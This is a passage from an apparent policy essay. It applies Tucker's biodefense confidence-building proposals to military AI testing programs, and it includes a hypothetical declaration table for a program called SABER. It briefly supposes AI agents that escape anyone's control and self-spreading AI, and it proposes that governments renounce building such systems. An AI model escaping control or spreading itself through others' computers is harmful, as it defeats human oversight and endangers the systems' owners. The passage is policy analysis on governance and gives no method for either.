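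The United States and China, the two countries whose counter-AI work matters most, did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The signers promised to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to make sure they can shut down models under their control, including models in training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

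Much of the call's wording leaves room to do little. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers recognized the value of better arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call was too weak.

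The signers also published slightly different texts. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the subjects on which the signers want immediate results. The Canadian version omits the word from that sentence. The difference may be only a late edit, and in any case the signers did not explain who would verify what.

### Tucker's remedies, one by one

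Tucker made five main proposals for reducing the suspicion that American biodefense caused. The first was that the United States declare every project, even if it kept the details of some secret. It never publicly adopted this rule, but from 2010 it let anyone read its yearly reports. This makes omissions easier to look for but cannot rule them out.

This proposal would transfer to AI fairly easily. If Harrigan's amendment became law, the public could learn from its text that a classified countermeasures program existed, what it was for and which office ran it. Intelligence agencies would resist such openness much more strongly, because admitting that they are testing a model against a particular country's networks would warn that country. They could still admit to having a program of that general kind and name the officials who oversee it.

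Joint work with allies has a more discouraging history. Tucker wanted to turn occasional projects with Canada and European countries into a formal system with shared oversight, so that other governments would know the United States wasn't acting alone. He hoped Russia might eventually take part. American agencies funded laboratories in several former Soviet countries, mainly to secure dangerous germs and track disease, and Russia presented some of these as evidence of a secret weapons program. This wasn't the system Tucker proposed, but it shows that a partner's involvement can fail to reassure governments that don't already trust the partner.

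Allies could usefully test AI equipment together, because many of them buy the same American systems. The Paris Call mentions an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation that could help them compare results. Cooperation among allies would do little to reassure China. A narrow project with China might reassure it if the project dealt with something both governments fear, such as by tracing AI agents that have escaped anyone's control. The players in RAND's Los Angeles exercise wanted better ways to trace such agents.

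Governments have tried outside review more seriously than any other remedy, though not where Tucker most wanted it. In December 2011, the biosecurity board that the Bush administration had announced in 2004 urged two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Three months later, it agreed that revised versions could be published. The scientists had already made the viruses, so the board could influence only who learned how to make them. The expert panel whose report led to the board had recommended reviewing research at the proposal stage, which makes much more sense.

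Tucker wanted a board drawn from several departments to review secret programs, and there is no public sign that any president created one. The AI equivalent would be a reviewer outside the Pentagon's AI office who examined each test before it began and could ask whether an attack would also work on civilian systems, and whether anyone had checked that the test was offline. Asking the second question would probably have prevented several of the accidents of 2026. The Paris Call's independent evaluators would examine companies' models, not governments' attack tools. The Paris Call's promise to whistleblowers is closer to what Tucker wanted, but the United States has not made that promise, and it is unclear whether the signers would extend it to people with classified jobs.

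Tucker thought the most effective step might be for the president to renounce making more dangerous germs solely to learn what an enemy could do. No president made that statement in the form he proposed. In October 2014 the government did pause funding for some experiments that might make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017 after adopting a review process. The pause was meant to address accidents and misuse more than foreign suspicion, so it is a poor test of whether renunciation would reassure a rival.

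Tucker also wanted government scientists to sign a code of conduct against such work. Even mild rules like this can become a diplomatic problem. At the August 2026 talks, the United States proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, which Chinese researchers helped write and which set out principles for scientists' codes of conduct. China had already agreed to drop the word "endorse" but would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

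A general promise not to invent attacks on AI would be a mistake, because testers have to try new attacks to find out whether their own equipment is safe. It would be more useful for a government to renounce only AI that spreads by itself through other people's computers, with an exception if somebody else had already released such a system and the president or prime minister approved a response. This follows Tucker's exception for engineered germs that already exist. The promise would rule out building Vermeer's hunter in advance, which would leave the government less prepared if a rogue AI ever appeared, and a rival could not check that the government had kept its word.

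The last remedy, favoring broad defenses over predicting individual weapons, has the best results. Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and vaccines were in use within a year, partly because companies had a method they could adapt to other germs. Tucker had hoped for weeks or months. The disease had killed well over a million people before the vaccines were in use, so Enemark's objection to relying on a quick response still holds. But nobody had to make a new germ to prepare for the disease, and no government could plausibly call the vaccines a weapons program.

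In AI, the same remedy means repairs and backups that help against any attacker. It needs no agreement with China, which makes it the easiest to adopt. But it does nothing about the most suspicious work, because a country can protect its own power grid while secretly preparing to attack another country's.

### An illustration: declaring SABER

The hypothetical declaration below adapts the BWC's yearly form to a program like SABER. DARPA already publishes some of this information.

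| Subject | What the declaration could state | What a rival still could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The program tests American ground vehicles and aircraft | Whether the same people also study foreign systems |
| Money | Yearly spending and the main contractors | Whether a secret budget pays for related work |
| Activity | The number of exercises and the general type of machine in each | What the testers actually tried |
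| New attacks | Whether any also work on civilian AI, and who decides when to warn its makers | Whether officials warned them about every one |
| Later use | Whether any tool went to a unit that attacks foreign systems | Whether somebody kept or passed on a copy |
| Accidents | Any test that reached an outside computer | Accidents that nobody noticed or admitted |

The declaration would leave out how the attacks work, how often they succeed, which models the vehicles use and which faults remain. Even a count could reveal too much. If the program had tested only one type of aircraft and declared that it had found a serious fault, an enemy would know where to look. The Pentagon could avoid this by combining results from several machines and waiting until engineers had repaired the faults. But engineers often cannot repair faults in AI models, so the Pentagon might never be able to report some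 of them.

A rival could check a few entries against other evidence. Congressional budget documents and contract notices would show whether the reported spending was about right, and satellites might spot vehicles at a test range. The entry on later use matters most and is the hardest to check. Inspectors can watch a government destroy its germs, though they may wonder whether it hid some. They learn much less from watching it delete software, because a copy takes seconds to make and almost no space to store.

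Unlike the BWC form, the declaration should cover every project, even a small one inside a large intelligence agency. Otherwise the United States could truthfully declare SABER, its least alarming program, and leave out the NSA's tests against foreign networks.

If the PLA filled in the form, American officials would probably not believe its entry on later use. But they would learn which office was responsible, roughly how much it spent and what kinds of equipment it tested, none of which China has published.
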